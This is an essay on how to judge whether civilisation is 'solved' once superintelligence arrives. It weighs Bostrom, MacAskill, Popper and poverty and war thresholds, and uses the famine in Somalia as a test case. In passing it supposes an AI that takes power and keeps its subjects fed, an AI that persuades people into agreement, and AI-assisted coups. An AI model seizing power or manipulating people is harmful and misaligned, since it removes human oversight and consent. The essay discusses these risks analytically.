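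They would also have political disputes. Scott Alexander, reviewing the book on his blog Astral Codex Ten, likes Bostrom's passing suggestion of zones without rescue machines, where a climber could face real danger. But a climber who fell into a crevasse might beg for rescue. Alexander asks whether the law should let people give up the right to rescue in advance, a question that wealth would not settle.

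### Viatopia

MacAskill, a moral philosopher, doesn't try to describe a solved civilisation. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AIs would look like. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he proposes aiming for "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future", much as lost hikers might sensibly climb to higher ground and look around before choosing a direction. He distrusts detailed utopias because every generation has designed some that its descendants found appalling.

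The philosopher John Rawls used "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests equivalents for a whole society, including wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds that a viatopia would help society choose well by keeping many futures open, encouraging people to reflect on their values and helping better arguments win over time. It would also be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn these arrangements.

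Some of these aims conflict. A constitution that nobody can easily overturn rules out every future that needs a different one, so somebody has to decide which parts to make permanent. It is also unclear how anyone could tell whether a society was on track for a destination nobody can describe. MacAskill could reply that a teenager can recognise a good education before choosing a career, but teenagers can see what education did for millions of people before them, and no earlier society has been through a transition to superintelligence.

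Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that a truly good future is a narrow target and that even a rich society could be a moral catastrophe. If they are right, a society could have everything on MacAskill's list and still fall short of a truly good future, perhaps because it was wrong about which beings matter.

Some critics would let markets determine what kind of civilisation we end up with, while governments keep several AI suppliers in competition and tax the harm those suppliers do. This programme is more definite than MacAskill's, but the competition rules and taxes would have to withstand attempts by superintelligent AI to get around them.

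### Removing definite evils

MacAskill contrasts viatopia with what the philosopher Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering". In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper argued that reformers should look for and fight society's most urgent evils instead of pursuing its greatest ultimate good.

One of Popper's reasons is that people agree about evils more easily than about ideals. Bostrom's interviewer at Clearer Thinking similarly observes that nearly everyone wants less illness and poverty, but people disagree about what society should be like. Another reason is that small reforms are easier to learn from. A government that introduces unemployment insurance can see roughly what effect it had and change it, but one that rebuilds the whole society at once can't tell which change caused which result. Popper also thought that following a blueprint for decades would require a few people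 to hold a great deal of power, and that they would silence the complaints they needed to hear to find their mistakes.

MacAskill objects that piecemeal reform gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together. Governments might have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to invest in security, and a reformer who took one problem at a time might choose the short-term benefit. The objection is a little unfair to Popper, who did say to tackle the most urgent evils first. But those are usually evils that people already suffer from, and a future takeover has no victims yet.

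Popper's method also requires that people can survive and correct their mistakes, as they can with mistakes in unemployment insurance. By definition, people could not recover from a takeover, so trial and error is a poor way to find out how much control to give an AI.

### Thresholds

The simplest proposal is to call civilisation solved when a few of the worst evils have ended: famine, war between great powers and extreme poverty.

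The fall in extreme poverty shows that progress towards such a standard is possible. The number of people living on less than $3 a day, the World Bank's current line for extreme poverty, fell from about 2.3 billion in 1990 to about 800 million in 2025. These figures depend on how the bank measures poverty. In June 2025, it raised the line from $2.15 and brought in new price and survey data, which increased its estimate for 2022 by about 125 million people.

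Peace is harder to confirm. The United States and China fought each other in Korea until 1953, and no great powers have fought a major war against each other in the 73 years since. Suppose such wars start at random, at an average rate of $r$ a year. The chance of $T$ years without one is then

$$e^{-rT}.$$

Even if wars happen once every 50 years on average, there is a 23% chance of going 73 years without one. It would take about 3,000 years of peace to show with 95% confidence that the annual risk was below one in a thousand. A superintelligence might estimate the risk much sooner by working out what causes wars, but people would have to trust its explanation.

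A brutal dictatorship could pass all three tests, and so could an AI that had taken power and kept its subjects fed and peaceful, like the one in Thompson's model that taxes people forever. Adding a test for political freedom would help, but fewer people will agree to a list as it gets longer. Thresholds are therefore better as a minimum than as a definition of success.

### The same questions for each

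| Proposal | Who judges | Can people recognise success? | Does the work end? | Could a superintelligence deliver it quickly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved world | Its inhabitants | They could recognise the technology, but might disagree about the good life | Most research would, but governing would not | Perhaps much of the technology; Bostrom assumes the politics |
| Viatopia | People who are still working out their values | Only in part, because nobody knows the destination | Only if society settles on a destination | Wealth and knowledge sooner than trust or reflection |
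| Piecemeal reform | People who suffer from the evil, through complaints and votes | Yes, for one evil at a time | No, because new evils appear | Some remedies, but social trials take real time |
| Thresholds | Whoever sets and measures the lines | Fairly soon for famine and poverty, very slowly for war | Rarely, because most evils can return | It depends on what stands in the way |

The people judging Bostrom's solved world are the least reliable judges, because at technological maturity they could edit their own desires. A government could make its society count as a success by altering its citizens until they liked it, much as a very persuasive AI could get people to agree with it. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* objects that Bostrom never explores how anyone other than humans would fare. If AIs have interests that matter, asking only humans whether they are satisfied would leave out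 most of the population.

All four proposals differ from a solved game because the civilisations they describe would need upkeep. The proof that checkers is a draw holds permanently, but people have to keep renewing most social achievements, which a new government, a drought or a change of taste can undo. Eradicating smallpox came close to the finality of a proof, because the virus had no animal host from which it could return.

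### What it would take to end famine

Famine is a good test case because it has an official definition. The United Nations and aid agencies classify an area as in famine when at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of children are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from hunger, alone or combined with disease. Ending famine takes knowledge, resources and political consent, and a superintelligence would help more with some of these than with others.

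Donors had months of warnings before the 2011 famine in Somalia, so a lack of knowledge was not the main problem. Forecasters started warning of a crisis in the second half of 2010, and the United Nations declared a famine the following July. About 260,000 people died, roughly half of them before the declaration. A more accurate forecast might still have persuaded donors to act sooner.

The world had enough food too. Its farms now supply nearly 3,000 kilocalories per person per day, while relief agencies plan on about 2,100. Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that even a regional famine need not result from a shortage of food. Two to three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, though he estimated that the food supply was only about 5% below its average for the previous five years. Prices had risen beyond what rural labourers could pay. Some historians think the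 harvest was worse than Sen estimated, but he was right that people starve when they can't obtain food, whatever the total supply.

Consent was a much bigger obstacle in Somalia. The armed group al-Shabaab controlled much of the south and had banned many aid agencies, and American anti-terrorism laws made others afraid to work there. When a severe drought returned six years later, in 2017, people were no more intelligent, but donors paid sooner, agencies reached more people and Somalia avoided a famine.

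A superintelligence could improve the forecasts within days. It could probably make food cheaper to grow and deliver within a few years, though new crops still need growing seasons. It might also find terms that an armed group would accept. If it didn't, the quick alternative would be to deliver food without permission, for example with drones that the group couldn't shoot down. The AI would then be solving a problem in the territory by defeating the institution that controlled it. Whoever controlled the drones could later use them to withhold food.

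The four proposals imply different judgments of that rescue. By the threshold standard, it would be a success as soon as the deaths stopped. Popper would have wanted people to be able to complain about the rescuers and remove them. MacAskill could reasonably ask whether it left Somalis better able to choose their own future. In Bostrom's solved world, someone would have dealt with the problem long before a rescue was needed.

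*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, by the philosopher Tanya de Villiers-Botha, treats hunger, poverty and climate change as coordination problems, since solving them would require many people who act in their own short-term interest to act differently. She adds that a solution must work, fit the available time and resources, and be morally acceptable to everyone, and that there may be no such solution.

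She is right that consent is often the hard part, but requiring everyone's acceptance is too strict a test. Somalia avoided famine in 2017 because aid reached enough people, which did not require everyone to approve of how it was delivered. She also argues that a maximally intelligent AI would take too long to calculate, while a more limited one might lack the abilities it needed. But relief agencies need only an AI that does some part of the job better than they do now. Her doubts about AI's abilities rest on research published by 2024, and systems have improved a great deal since then. Her objection to worsening climate change now in the hope of a later cure is stronger, because it requires only that the damage is certain and the cure uncertain.

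*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) is more hopeful about coordination. It suggests that AI delegates could share secrets while negotiating, report only the final deal and then forget everything else. An armed group could let such a system route food convoys around its positions without revealing those positions to its enemies. This might remove an obstacle to consent, but only if both sides trusted the system to forget. It would not help if a commander wanted the people in a region to starve.

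### Leaving the rest to aligned AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse nevertheless reject the belief that alignment is the only problem that matters. On that view, people either fail to align superintelligence and permanently lose power, or succeed and use it to solve everything else. They accept that some work can wait, such as searching for new drugs by hand, which will achieve little if an AI can soon search far faster. But other problems arise before the superintelligence that is supposed to solve them, or become much harder to solve once it exists.

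Their clearest example of a problem that may arrive early is a coup, in which a group seizes a country with the help of an AI well short of superintelligence. A more capable system that arrived later might be perfectly aligned with its owners, but they would be the people who had seized power. The example shows that "aligned" is ambiguous in the opposing view. If it means obedient to whoever is in charge, an aligned AI could make a dictatorship permanent. If it means good for humanity, the AI might refuse to help, but its developers would have to decide what is good for humanity before building it.

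Agreements to share power are an example of something that may become impossible later. Suppose two countries are racing to build superintelligence, and the winner will control everything. If $u(s)$ is the value a country places on controlling a share $s$ of the world's resources, with $u(0) = 0$, and $p$ is its chance of winning, it prefers a guaranteed share to the race when

$$u(s) > p\,u(1).$$

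Extra resources usually matter less to someone who already has a lot. If a share $s$ of the world has value $u(s) = \sqrt{s}$ to each country, and each has an even chance of winning, both would accept any guaranteed share above a quarter, so many deals would suit both. Once one country has won, it has no reason to accept less than everything. The argument fails if a leader values the last tenth of the world as much as the first, because no division is then better for both sides than the race. Even a good deal needs a way to hold the winner to it.

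Many preparations also take years, however capable the AI is. Countries have to negotiate treaties, officials have to learn enough to judge the advice they receive, and voters may have to wait for the next election to replace a leader. MacAskill and Moorhouse show what happens when technology speeds up and people do not by imagining the events of the past century squeezed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed the Americans would have chosen a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

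Superintelligent advisers would probably help people get more done in those 31 hours, as a defender of the all-or-nothing view could point out. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that such advisers might help significantly, but they expect human brains and institutional schedules to keep slowing decisions down. The defender could also say that all this preparation is useless if alignment fails. That is a good reason to put alignment first, but a lawyer who can draft a treaty on sharing power usually can't do alignment research, so the two kinds of work compete less than they seem to.

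The people receiving the advice would also have to be willing to take it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that officials could already get better advice by listening to impartial experts, but often choose advisers for their loyalty or shared politics. A president who dismisses economists for disagreeing with him could also dismiss a superintelligence that disagreed, or ask its supplier for one that agrees.
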